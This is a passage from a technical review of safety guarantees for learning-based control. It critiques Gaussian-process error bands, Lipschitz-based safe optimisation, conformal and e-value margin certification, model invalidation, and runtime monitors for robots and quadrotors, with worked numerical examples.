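Engineers usually fit the length scale to the same data as the band, but the theorem assumes that the kernel is correct and fixed in advance. Scampicchio and colleagues add that the standard fitting procedure can give unreliable values because it may stop at a local optimum. The 2021 paper gives results for moderate errors in the kernel, but does not resolve how to include the fitting in the guarantee.

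### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz-only method in the table, which Fiedler and colleagues call LoSBO, uses Gaussian process regression only to choose promising settings. It decides which settings are safe from a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement noise. After measuring a performance y at one setting, it counts another setting at distance d as safe if

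y − E − L·d ≥ threshold.

If y is 1.5, the threshold is 1, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within 0.2 of the first is safe, because the true performance at the first setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most L·d over a distance d. The guarantee doesn't involve a probability, and the engineer can adjust β freely because it no longer affects safety.

This method made no unsafe trials and performed better than SafeOpt did with the true norm. But the researchers calculated L from the test functions, taking the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. Its success, like that in the drone and cart simulations, therefore doesn't show whether an engineer could find a large enough L for an unknown function. If the true L in the example were 4, the performance at a setting 0.2 away could be as low as 0.6.

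Like SafeOpt, the new method needs L. It no longer needs the norm, but it does need the noise bound E, which rules out Gaussian noise. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) reject estimating L from trials on the machine, since those trials would already have to be safe. The 2025 summary suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Unlike SafeOpt, the method has no proof that it will eventually find the best setting it can reach safely, although the researchers saw no run in which it failed to explore properly.

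Noise near the threshold can also make a safe setting look unsafe and trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, the team set E to twice the actual noise bound in their experiments, which makes the method more cautious.

An engineer could replace βσ in a barrier filter in the same way. The resulting bound would be like the one Knuth and colleagues use for learned models, and would depend on the same uncertain estimate of L.

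### Estimating the norm from data

Two papers from another group keep the norm and try to estimate it. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise. Each function is a sum of 100 kernel bumps. The measurements determine some of the bumps' coefficients, and the method draws the rest at random between −a and a, for an a the engineer chooses. It then averages the functions' norms and adds a margin for the limited number of draws. The resulting estimate is at least the true norm, with a chosen probability, if the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions.

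This assumption depends heavily on the engineer's settings. Before any measurements, a random sum of 100 bumps with a = 1 typically has a norm of about 5.8, and doubling a doubles the norm, whatever machine the engineer is studying. In the paper's example, the true norm was 1, and the method required a bound of 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The first figure probably reflects the settings more than the function. If the true norm had been 20 and the measurements had missed the function's rough parts, a similar estimate would have been far too small.

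The paper acknowledges that some functions violate the assumption. In one test, the researchers deliberately set *a* to 0.04 for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while the new method stayed safe. But the paper notes that with *a* this small, the estimate may come from a neural network that the method also uses, in which case the theorem gives no useful assurance.

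*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) ranks the norms instead of averaging them. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the method draws 1,000 random functions, discards about 78 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher. The new assumption is that, given the measurements, the true norm is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. If so, there is 99 per cent confidence that the estimate has at least a 90 per cent probability of being no smaller than the true norm. Together with δ = 1 per cent for the noise, this gives a safety probability of about 89 per cent, compared with the 99 per cent SafeOpt guarantees when the norm bound is correct.

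In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the estimate was too small only twice. But these functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, with norms between 1 and 10. With the paper's settings of about 500 bumps and a = 1, a random function typically has a norm of around 13 before any measurements. The method therefore started with an advantage it might not have on a real machine. The researchers mention that their settings allow norms of up to 500, but a random draw would almost never come close.

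The paper gives an example of a function that differs from the random ones, whose bumps are spread evenly over all settings. If a system's state is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, it slowly shrinks to zero, but if it is multiplied by 1.0001, it grows without limit. A performance score based on the state therefore changes abruptly between two nearly identical settings. The researchers expect such rough behaviour in unsafe regions, which a safe algorithm avoids sampling. They use the example to argue for separate norms in small regions around the data. These local norms reduce the problem as long as the algorithm stays away from the abrupt change.

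Tokmak and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their assumption in effect requires being able to sample from nature's distribution of functions, which puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting. They argue that guessing a norm in advance, as SafeOpt does, also restricts which functions are possible, without using any data. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't make their guarantee frequentist.

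The step from one trial to many is also doubtful. The proof has the method keep the smallest estimate so far, and assumes that this estimate is no more likely to be too small than a single estimate. But the smallest estimate is too small whenever any of them is. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being too small, the smaller of two could have up to a 20 per cent chance.

The team also tuned a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials, all of them safe. This shows the method can work on hardware, but one tuning run can't confirm an assumption about how the true function compares with random ones.

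### Open problems in predictive control

Scampicchio and colleagues survey model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead and replans after each step. They report many successful applications of Gaussian processes but many open theoretical questions. The error bands they review typically depend on quantities that are usually unknown, including the RKHS norm, so engineers still tend to choose β by rule of thumb. Scampicchio and colleagues consider the resulting bands very useful in practice.

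When planning several steps ahead, each uncertain prediction becomes the input to the next, so the exact distribution of later states usually has no formula. Many methods treat the errors at successive steps as independent. But if the same unknown error function acts at every step, the errors can all be in the same direction. If the boat's predicted drift is off by 0.02 m/s throughout ten one-second steps, its predicted position is off by 20 centimetres. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s would typically add up to only about 6 centimetres.

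The amount of data is also a problem. An hour of logging at 50 readings a second produces 180,000 residuals, so the matrix K has more than 32 billion entries. Engineers therefore use approximations. According to the 2021 paper, the theorem still holds if they use fewer readings and leave the kernel unchanged. With other approximations, they must also bound the resulting error in μ and σ and widen the band to cover it.

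## Statistical certification of the margin

The bands from Gaussian process regression depend on an assumption about the shape of the error function. An engineer can avoid that assumption by counting how often recorded errors exceed a proposed margin. The count is evidence about future errors only if they resemble the recorded ones, and in a control system the margin can change the errors. Conformal prediction sets the margin from earlier runs. A newer method based on e-values starts with a large margin and tests smaller ones while the machine runs.

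### Split conformal prediction with nine runs

Suppose an engineer makes nine test runs with a robot and records the largest model error in each. The sorted errors, in centimetres per second, are 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.5, 6.3, 7.0, 8.8 and 12.4. For a failure allowance of 20 per cent, split conformal prediction multiplies 0.8 by one more than the number of runs, rounds up if necessary, and uses the error with that rank as the bound. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the bound is the eighth error, 8.8 centimetres per second.

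The reasoning assumes that the tenth run is exchangeable with the first nine, which means that every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It has an 80 per cent chance of taking one of the lowest eight, in which case it is at most 8.8. This holds for any distribution of the errors. "Split" refers to keeping these runs separate from the data used to fit the model.

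For an allowance of 10 per cent, the bound is the largest of the nine errors, 12.4. For 5 per cent, the bound would be the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so it is infinite. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) note in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* that an allowance of δ needs at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 5 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

The 80 per cent is an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineer could have collected. The true coverage for any one set may be higher or lower, and Hsu and Tsukamoto give its distribution. With nine runs, there is a 20 per cent chance that the bound covers less than 70 per cent of future runs. With 200 runs and an allowance of 10 per cent, the coverage is usually between 88 and 92 per cent, but it falls below 90 per cent for almost half of all calibration sets.

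### How the margin changes the data behind it

Hsu and Tsukamoto use the conformal bound as the model-error bound in the barrier condition. They assume that the error in a new run is exchangeable with the calibration errors, and they don't require the same control inputs in every run. But once the filter uses this bound, it issues different control inputs, and the errors may depend on those inputs.

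Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The system should keep its state x at or above zero. The model is ẋ = u, but the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a command meant to raise x lowers it. The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and use the constant command u = −u₀, which actually raises x, so every run is safe.

With u₀ = 0.1, five-second runs, an allowance of 10 per cent and plenty of calibration data, their formula gives a bound of r = 0.41. For h = x and γ = 1, the robust barrier condition is then u ≥ 0.41 − x. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter therefore replaces the harmless command of −0.1 with a positive one, which drives x below zero. Solving the equation shows that the system leaves the safe set within five seconds from 41 per cent of starting states, although the conformal bound appeared to limit failures to 10 per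 cent.

Recalibrating doesn't help in this example. At x = 0 the filter commands at least r, and the model error is then at least 2r, so no positive margin covers the errors it causes. The example is extreme because the model has the wrong sign. With a better model, a larger margin might increase the errors only slightly, and repeated calibration could converge.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the problem by changing the controller in stages. At each stage they collect new runs under the current controller, add an allowance for how much the errors could grow when the margin changes, and restrict the change so that the growth stays within the allowance. This restores a guarantee for each new controller, but calculating the growth requires the five Lipschitz constants mentioned earlier.

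Other methods make different assumptions about the change:

- Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new one. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest it as a way to relax exchangeability, at the cost of a coverage gap that grows with the difference between the runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the weights usually depend on probability ratios that the engineer has to estimate.
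- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a safe controller to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method needs to know how likely each controller is to choose each action, and it assumes that the situations the controller meets keep the same distribution. An ordinary barrier filter always gives the same command in the same state, so where two filters disagree, data from one contain no examples of the other's command.
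- *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates a separate bound for each small region of states and assumes that the error distribution changes little within a region. This doesn't work in the example above, where the error at a given x depends on the command.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its exchangeability assumption may fail because the deployed system may switch between its main controller and its safe one at different moments than the system that produced the calibration data.

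### From an error band to a disturbance set

A controller may also have to estimate its state from incomplete measurements. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply conformal prediction to the estimation error, the difference between the true and estimated states. They compute their barrier function from the worst that a disturbance could do over a fixed period. The function uses the estimated state, so they need to know how far the errors can push the estimate.

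They simulated a vehicle that measures its position but not its velocity. They ran it 500 times, recorded the largest estimation error in each run and took the 476th smallest value, 0.0742, for an allowance of 5 per cent. This bound covers only the sampling times, which are 0.02 seconds apart. Turning it into a disturbance set takes three more steps:

1. The error between samples grows at a rate of at most L_ε times its size plus w̄. With the paper's values, L_ε = 0 and w̄ = 0.0146, the error radius grows to 0.0745 by the next sample.
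2. The difference between the measured and predicted positions is at most L_h times this radius plus v̄, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the measurement function and v̄ bounds the measurement noise. With L_h = 1 and v̄ = 0.1315, this gives 0.206.
3. The estimator multiplies this difference by at most L_est = 2. The disturbance set is therefore a ball of radius 0.41.

The filter must satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance in this ball. It also treats each obstacle as larger by the error radius.

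Jahanshahi and Chen state that the guarantee requires these bounds to be valid, but two of their values appear too small. The noise in each of the two position measurements can reach 0.1, so the combined noise can reach 0.141, which exceeds the v̄ of 0.1315. If the noise is uniform and independent, about one reading in a hundred exceeds v̄, and more than nine in ten five-second runs include one. Even when the estimation error is zero, noise and disturbance can change it at a rate of 0.32, about twenty times w̄. Using values that fit the paper's equations (L_ε = 2.24, w̄ = 0.32 and v̄ = 0.1415) raises the error radius from 0.0745 to 0.084 and the disturbance radius from 0.41 to 0.45. The guarantee doesn't hold as calculated, although the correction would hardly change the vehicle's path because the obstacles have a radius of 2.

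The calibration also depends on how the disturbance varies over time. The estimator never uses measurements to correct its velocity estimate. A steady push of 0.1, which is within the paper's limits, takes the velocity error past 0.0742 in less than a second and to 0.5 after five seconds. The calibration runs used random disturbances, which largely cancel out, so a run with a steady push isn't exchangeable with them.

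Because the radius affects the filter, Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius settles. In their example, the command affects the true and estimated velocities equally, so it doesn't affect the error and the circularity doesn't arise. They report that the vehicle was safe more often than the promised 95 per cent, but don't say how many test runs they made.

### Testing smaller margins with e-values

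Trakas and colleagues set the margin without any earlier calibration runs, starting from their known safe margin c_max.

After each step, the controller calculates the barrier loss, which is how far h fell below its predicted value. The exceedance risk of a margin c is the probability that the next loss will be greater than c, given everything known so far, including the command just chosen.

The engineer picks a list of candidate margins below c_max. The simulations use seven, from 30 to 90 per cent of c_max.

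**Collecting evidence.** For each candidate, the controller tests the hypothesis that the exceedance risk is at least α at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. At each step, the controller multiplies it by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeds the candidate and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the changes. In the paper's example, α is 10 per cent and λ is 0.5. The evidence grows by a factor of 1.05 after each step without an exceedance and shrinks to 0.55 of its value after an exceedance. If the risk is exactly 10 per cent, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the risk is higher, the average is below 1. So while the hypothesis is true, the evidence can't be expected to grow.

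**Issuing a certificate.** By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow at any step has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. With δ = 5 per cent, the controller therefore certifies a candidate when the evidence for it reaches 20. This takes 62 consecutive steps without an exceedance, since 1.05^62 is 20.6. One exceedance raises the total to 75 steps.

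The controller may check the evidence after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because the inequality covers all times at once. A larger λ can make certification faster. With the largest value allowed, 1/(1 − α), certification takes only 29 steps if no exceedance occurs, but a single exceedance permanently reduces the evidence to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore average the evidence over several values of λ.

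Testing several candidates doesn't raise the chance of a false certificate. Any loss that exceeds a large candidate also exceeds every smaller one, so the larger candidate always has at least as much evidence in its favour. The steps needn't be independent, and the controller may change its behaviour during the test. Each factor concerns only the next loss after the controller has chosen its command, so the circularity that undermines conformal prediction doesn't affect the certificate.

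### Carrying a certificate forward

In the example with 62 clean steps, the certificate means only that the risk was below 10 per cent at some step during the test. The step is unknown, and the risk may have risen since. In a second example, Trakas and colleagues simulated daily share prices and used the relative fall in price as the loss. With α = 5 per cent, the method certified a margin of 2.3 per cent on day 725, after 21 exceedances. The risk was below 5 per cent that day but later rose above 5 per cent again.

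To use a certified margin, the controller needs a limit on how much the risk may have grown since the test. Trakas and colleagues assume that, compared with any earlier step s, the risk at step t has increased by at most

L_x·‖x_t − x_s‖ + L_u·‖u_t − u_s‖ + Δ_t.

The first two terms allow for changes in the state and the command, and Δ_t allows for drift, a change in the disturbance itself. The controller can't determine when the risk was low, so it takes the largest value of this sum over all steps of the test. It may use the candidate only if that value is at most α₀ − α, where α₀ is the risk limit per step. It picks the smallest candidate that passes, or returns to c_max if none does.

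With α₀ = 0.30 and α = 0.25, the risk may grow by 0.05. If the drift allowance is 0.0005 per step, as in the simulations, drift alone uses this up in 100 steps. The controller therefore starts new tests at regular intervals and gives each test a share of the overall error probability δ. The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the exceedance risk of the margin in use stays at or below α₀ at every step.

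### The maze simulations

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a 9-by-9-metre maze with six interior walls and 13 cones. The robot chose a command every 0.2 seconds, and a disturbance then moved it by up to 1 centimetre in a random direction. The researchers gave the controller the disturbance's maximum size, the fact that every direction was equally likely, and a limit on how fast the size distribution could change, but not the distribution itself. They set c_max to the 1-centimetre maximum and α₀ to 0.30, and ran each method 200 times.

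They compared their method with fixed margins of zero and c_max and with two methods that adjust the margin after every step. Both adaptive methods target a long-run average, as the adaptive intervals of Zhou and colleagues do, and here the target is exceedances in 30 per cent of steps. Adaptive conformal inference takes a quantile of the last 500 losses and adjusts which quantile it uses. Quantile tracking adjusts the margin directly, raising it by 0.14 millimetres after an exceedance and lowering it by 0.06 millimetres otherwise.

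The e-value method has four variants, which differ only in how they limit the growth in risk. V-U uses the same limits for every candidate. V-Δ adjusts them to the shape of nearby obstacles, V-L adjusts them to the distance from obstacles, and V-C does both and uses a tighter limit for drift.

In the table, the average margin is a fraction of c_max, averaged over each run and then over all runs. A violation is a step in which the true h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. The last column gives the percentage of runs in which the exceedance risk of the margin in use was above 0.30 at least once. The researchers calculated this risk from the simulated disturbance distribution, which the controller had no access to. The results for the variants use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.20.

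| Method | Average margin | Steps with a violation | Runs with risk above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin c_max | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| V-U | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| V-Δ | 0.97 | 0.2% | 0% |
| V-L | 0.62 | 4.8% | 0% |
| V-C | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |

With no margin, 24.9 per cent of steps had a violation, and the highest exceedance risk in a run averaged 0.67, compared with 0.20 with V-C. The mission time, the average time to reach the goal with any run that never reached it counted as 120 seconds, was 48.7 seconds with no margin, 51.3 with V-C and 54.4 with c_max. The smaller margins of V-C saved about three seconds compared with c_max.

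A certificate was false if the candidate's risk had been at least α throughout the test. In each of the five settings reported, at most 2.5 per cent of runs produced a false certificate. The guaranteed limit ranged from 2.5 to 20 per cent across these settings, and those with the strictest limits had no false certificates. No robot using the e-value method touched an obstacle.

V-C and quantile tracking had almost the same average margin, mission time and violation rate, but quantile tracking often let the risk rise above 0.30. Quantile tracking aims for an average over time, so this doesn't mean it failed at its task.

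### Risk per step, on average and per run

Suppose a mission lasts 270 steps, about as long as a run through the maze at c_max. Conformal prediction with a 10 per cent allowance per mission permits an exceedance in one mission out of ten. An average exceedance rate of 30 per cent per step permits 81 exceedances in every mission, and they could all be consecutive.

A limit of 30 per cent on the risk at every step also permits an average of 81 exceedances, but unlike a limit on the average, it makes long unbroken sequences of them unlikely. The limit applies whatever has just happened, so the probability that the next ten steps are all exceedances is at most 0.3^10, or about 0.0006 per cent. The limit is harder to meet when disturbances come in gusts, because halfway through a gust that exceeds the margin, another exceedance is almost certain.

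Trakas and colleagues also derive a limit for the whole run. Let n be the number of steps after the fallback period, the opening steps in which the controller must use c_max because no test can have finished. The probability that the state leaves the safe set is then at most

δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^n.

With α₀ = 0.30 and δ = 0.025, the smallest δ in the maze settings, the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 32.5 per cent after one step, 86 per cent after five and 99.7 per cent after ten. With δ = 0.20, as in the table, it reaches 100 per cent after five steps. Ten steps take two seconds in the maze, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the rest of the mission. The true probability can be much lower, because the formula counts every exceedance as an exit from the safe set.

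A useful guarantee for the whole run needs a far smaller α₀, about 0.02 per cent, to keep the risk from exceedances below 5 per cent over 270 steps. If the engineer sets α to half of that and δ to 5 per cent, certifying a candidate takes more than 31,000 consecutive clean steps, or nearly two hours of driving. The risk may then grow by only 0.01 percentage points, but the simulated drift allowance is 0.05 percentage points per step, so the certificate would expire before the controller could use it.

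### The assumptions that remain

The method assumes that with the margin c_max the filter always has a permitted input and the barrier loss never exceeds c_max. This is the same kind of worst-case bound the method was meant to replace, although it can be much cruder. Like the drone and cart simulations, the maze runs kept the disturbance within the assumed bound, so they don't test whether the bound holds.

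The constants L_x and L_u are another difficulty. The paper gives a general way to calculate them from Lipschitz constants of h, the model and the true dynamics, together with a limit on how concentrated the disturbance's distribution can be. For a disturbance of up to 1 centimetre in either direction, this method gives an L_x of at least 100 per metre. The robot would then use up a risk allowance of 0.05 by moving half a millimetre, but it travels about 12 centimetres per step.

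Trakas and colleagues avoided this in the maze by using the obstacles' shapes and the fact that disturbances were equally likely in every direction. Their L_x is 0.012 per metre, so the same allowance lasts for about 4 metres if nothing else changes. But this value depends on the directions being random. Suppose a steady wind moves the robot 8 millimetres north at each step. While the nearest obstacle is to the south, the loss is always zero, and the controller soon certifies a margin of 3 millimetres. When the robot approaches an obstacle to the north, every loss is 8 millimetres. If the main controller keeps heading for the obstacle, h falls towards −2 centimetres with the paper's γ of 0.25. These losses exceed the certified margin but don't cancel the certificate, because the controller withdraws it only when the calculated growth in risk is too large.

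The drift limit is the hardest assumption to justify outdoors. In the maze, the probability of a displacement in the upper half of the range rose only from 50 to about 63 per cent over a 270-step mission, but a sudden gust can change the distribution almost completely in a single step. When the researchers made the drift ten times faster and adjusted the limit to match, V-L went back to c_max almost all the time.

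A reasonable reply to these objections is that a guessed margin has to be both safe and small enough for the machine to be useful, while c_max only has to be safe and leave the filter a permitted input. An engineer might derive c_max from the strongest wind in which the robot is allowed to operate, and accept slow driving until the tests allow a smaller margin. In a warehouse, it may be easier to argue that the floor changes slowly than to say exactly how slippery it is. The certificates also don't depend on c_max, L_x, L_u or the drift limit. If one of those numbers is wrong, the controller may use a certificate when it shouldn't, but the certificate is still valid evidence about the period of the test.

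The simulations give this reply some support. Trakas and colleagues reduced the calculated growth in risk to a quarter of its proper value to simulate a bad underestimate. With slow drift and the V-L variant, the risk still never exceeded 0.30 in 200 maze runs. When they ignored the growth altogether, the risk exceeded 0.30 in 5.5 per cent of runs, or 12 per cent with the faster drift. The calculated limits were therefore cautious for this robot and this disturbance, but the disturbance came from random directions and changed gradually.

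## Checking a bound while the system runs

The e-value certificates limit how often exceedances occur. They can't show that a worst-case bound such as c_max is true, though data can show that it is false. If an engineer assumes that a current never exceeds 0.1 m/s, one accurate reading of 0.3 m/s refutes that bound. Even a million readings below 0.1 m/s don't prove it, because the next one may be higher.

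An engineer could choose an optimistically small uncertainty bound, compare it with measurements while the machine runs, and switch to a safer controller when the measurements contradict it. Whether this keeps the machine safe depends on how early the contradiction appears and on what the safer controller can still do.

### Model invalidation

Robust control, the study of controllers that tolerate bounded errors in their models, has had a formal version of this test since the 1980s. In *Model Invalidation*, Smith and Doyle (1989) consider a model with two unknown parts, a noise signal and a perturbation. The perturbation is an unmodelled part of the dynamics that changes how the machine responds to its inputs. The engineer sets a bound on each, then tests whether any noise and perturbation within these bounds could have produced the recorded inputs and outputs. If none could, the model and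 its bounds cannot all be correct.

The journal version, *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992), turns the test into an optimisation problem. A program finds the smallest noise that, with some allowed perturbation, reproduces the recorded data exactly. If this noise has more energy than the bound permits, the model is wrong. The test needs no assumptions about the real machine, since the bounds are part of the model.

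Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term, because experiments can only invalidate a model. A model can also pass their test when it should fail. The program checks each frequency separately, and the perturbations it finds may not combine into one that is possible in a real machine. For example, the combined perturbation might have to respond to an input before the input arrives.

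Their method uses frequency-domain data. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, instead test a model directly on the machine's readings in time order.

Noise and perturbation can also produce the same residual. If a robot is commanded to move at 0.20 m/s and its measured speed is 0.17 m/s, the difference could come from measurement error or slipping wheels. If the wheels are slipping but the engineer attributes the difference to measurement error, the model-error bound in the filter stays too small.

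Oomen and Bosgra (2008), in *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control*, explain that this freedom makes the problem ill-posed and can give overly optimistic results. They propose repeating the same command many times, because noise averages out but slipping doesn't. A larger command also helps, because at 0.40 m/s the same proportion of slip reduces the speed by 0.06 m/s, which is too much to attribute to noise bounded at 0.03 m/s.

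### Two measurements and a Lipschitz constant

*Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) develops a similar test for an unknown function. The engineer assumes a limit L on the function's slope and a limit ε on the measurement error. The feasible systems set contains every function that respects L and passes within ε of every reading. If the set is empty, at least one of the two limits is wrong.

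For two readings y₁ and y₂ taken a distance r apart, the set contains at least one function if

|y₂ − y₁| ≤ 2ε + L·r.

Suppose a robot's unexplained drift measures 0.02 m/s at one place and 0.11 m/s half a metre further on. The engineer has assumed that the drift changes with position at a rate of at most L = 0.1 per second, and that each measurement is off by at most ε = 0.01 m/s. Under these assumptions, the two readings can differ by at most 0.5L + 2ε = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 m/s. They differ by 0.09 m/s, so no drift function that satisfies the assumptions fits both readings.

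The two readings don't show which assumption is false, because raising either L to 0.14 or ε to 0.02 would restore consistency. Milanese and Novara therefore plot the boundary between the combinations of constants that the data rule out and those that they don't.

If the second reading had been 0.06 m/s, the assumptions would have passed the check. But the two readings would be consistent with any L of at least 0.04, including 0.1 and 100. The smallest L that passes is the sampled slope after allowing for noise so, like the largest sampled slope, it can be lower than the true constant. The choice of L affects the bound away from the data. One metre beyond the second reading, L = 0.1 limits the drift to 0.17 m/s, while L = 0.3 would allow 0.37 m/s.

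*Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) treats the disturbance bound as unknown and discards the values that new data contradict. The data can only rule out values that are too small, since a larger bound permits every disturbance that a smaller one does.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) uses earlier readings and a Lipschitz constant to calculate upper and lower limits on the dynamics at every state, then checks whether a new trajectory fits between them. A trajectory that doesn't fit can't have come from the same system, provided the constants are correct, but one that fits might still have come from a different system.

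When the Lipschitz constant is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from sampled slopes. An underestimate makes the limits too tight, so the program may reject a trajectory that the system really produced, and the monitor raises a false alarm. In a barrier filter, an underestimate leads to missed dangers instead.

### Intervening before the bound fails

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) builds a running check into a safety filter. A machine learns a task by trial and error, and a safe controller overrides the learner when necessary. An unknown function d(x) describes the difference between the model and the machine.

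They estimate d(x) by Gaussian process regression and use the resulting band as the disturbance bound. In their experiments, the learned band has a 95 per cent probability, in the Bayesian sense, of containing d at any one state.

A program calculates a safety function V from the bound. V(x) is the smallest margin from the constraints that the machine will ever have if it starts at x, the controller applies the best possible inputs, and the disturbance does as much harm as the bound allows. The safe set contains the states with V ≥ 0, so V serves as a barrier function.

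Calculating V can take minutes, during which the machine may collect readings that contradict the bound. So after each new reading, the monitor updates the probability λ that d at the current state still lies within the bound used to calculate V. If λ falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the state is deep inside the safe set.

Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and the updated estimate of d is 1.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then λ is 84 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the safe controller takes over once the estimate passes 1.58 m/s², so it can act before d exceeds the bound. A higher threshold gives earlier warnings but more unnecessary interventions.

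Old data can delay the warning. Suppose the regression has 90 readings near zero at one state, and the disturbance there jumps to 3 m/s². The estimate is roughly the average of all the readings, so it reaches 2 m/s² only after 180 new ones, which take 3.6 seconds at 50 readings a second. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the regression when conditions change slowly, so that old readings count for less.

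### Why one level set is enough

Fisac and colleagues prove that the disturbance bound needs to hold only on one level set of V, all the states where V equals some number a ≥ 0. If it does, the safe controller can keep V at or above a forever from any state where V is at least a. The state changes continuously, so it must reach the level set before V can drop below a, and there the safe controller prevents V from falling.

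The robot at the wall has a top speed of 0.25 m/s, and the push on it is assumed to be at most 0.1 m/s. Its velocity can change at once, so V is its distance from the wall. If a fan produces a push of up to 0.3 m/s within a metre of the wall, while the push further out stays below 0.1 m/s, the bound is false near the wall but true at 1.2 metres. The robot never enters the airflow if the safe controller acts whenever the robot comes within 1.2 metres. But if the controller waits until the robot reaches the wall, the fan can overpower the motors, because its push can exceed the robot's top speed.

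The theorem doesn't identify the level set on which the bound holds. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose a global test, which calculates the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one level set between V = 0 and the machine's current value of V. The safe controller takes over when this probability falls to a threshold.

The global test is hard to run in real time because the numerical methods available to the team could handle only about 25 sample points together, which is very few for several level sets. A version that needs less computation examines each level set separately, with about 25 points on each, and uses the highest probability. In the experiments, the team used λ, which concerns only the current state. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with a probability of at least λ, the safe controller will keep V from falling at that moment.

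### The fan experiment

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors learning to follow a vertical path in a room. In one flight, the team replaced a cautious initial bound with one the regression had learned from 10 seconds of data. The new safe set was too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the safe controller repeatedly stopped it from descending. After a second update, based on 20 seconds of data, the interventions ended.

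Another flight tested a change that the designers hadn't included in the model. The disturbance bound was ±2 m/s², which was ample for ordinary flight. At about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor used part of its control effort to stay level in the airflow. This disturbed its vertical motion, and the disturbance grew as the quadrotor descended.

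The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the monitor. With the monitor running, the safe controller overrode the learner when the readings near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

The experiment shows that a monitor can prevent a crash when the bound is false, but the conditions were favourable. The vehicle met the weaker airflow first, which gave it time to respond. Climbing was also clearly the right response, because it took the vehicle away from both the floor and the fan.

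This second advantage matters because the safe controller used the same V as the filter, and the team had calculated V from the bound that the readings now contradicted. Near the floor, a false bound hardly affects the choice of command, since more thrust moves the vehicle away from the floor under almost any bound. The safe direction is less obvious when the vehicle is between two obstacles. If the bound underestimates the wind near one of them, the safe controller may steer towards that obstacle.

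### Faster updates of the safe set

The original framework ran on a model with two state variables, height and vertical speed. Herbert, Choi and colleagues extended it to a quadrotor model with ten state variables in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021). They split the model into three smaller parts, started each update from the previous safe set, and solved the problem on a coarse grid before moving to a finer one. In a timing comparison, an update took about two minutes instead of three hours.

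While an update runs, the vehicle stays in a smaller level set where the old bound still appears to hold. In a simulated flight, updates of the ten-variable model took 207 seconds on average, so the smaller set must protect the vehicle for several minutes. Herbert and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. It replaces a doubtful bound more quickly, but the vehicle still has to detect the problem and reach the smaller set in time.

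### Monitors derived from proofs

Monitors can also come from formal proofs. *ModelPlex* (2016), by Mitsch and Platzer, starts from a model that a computer-assisted proof has shown to be safe and derives a formula that relates each measured state to the next. If the formula holds, the verified model permits the observed change; otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

For the boat with a half-metre margin, such a formula would require the measured distance to fall short of the prediction by at most half a metre. The boat that hit the quay would have failed this check on its first step.

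The proof ensures that the monitor checks the right condition, but a check on past motion can detect a deviation only after it has happened. *ModelPlex* therefore adds a monitor that checks whether the controller's next decision would remain safe despite a limited deviation from the model. The engineer has to supply that limit, so this second monitor depends on another assumed bound.

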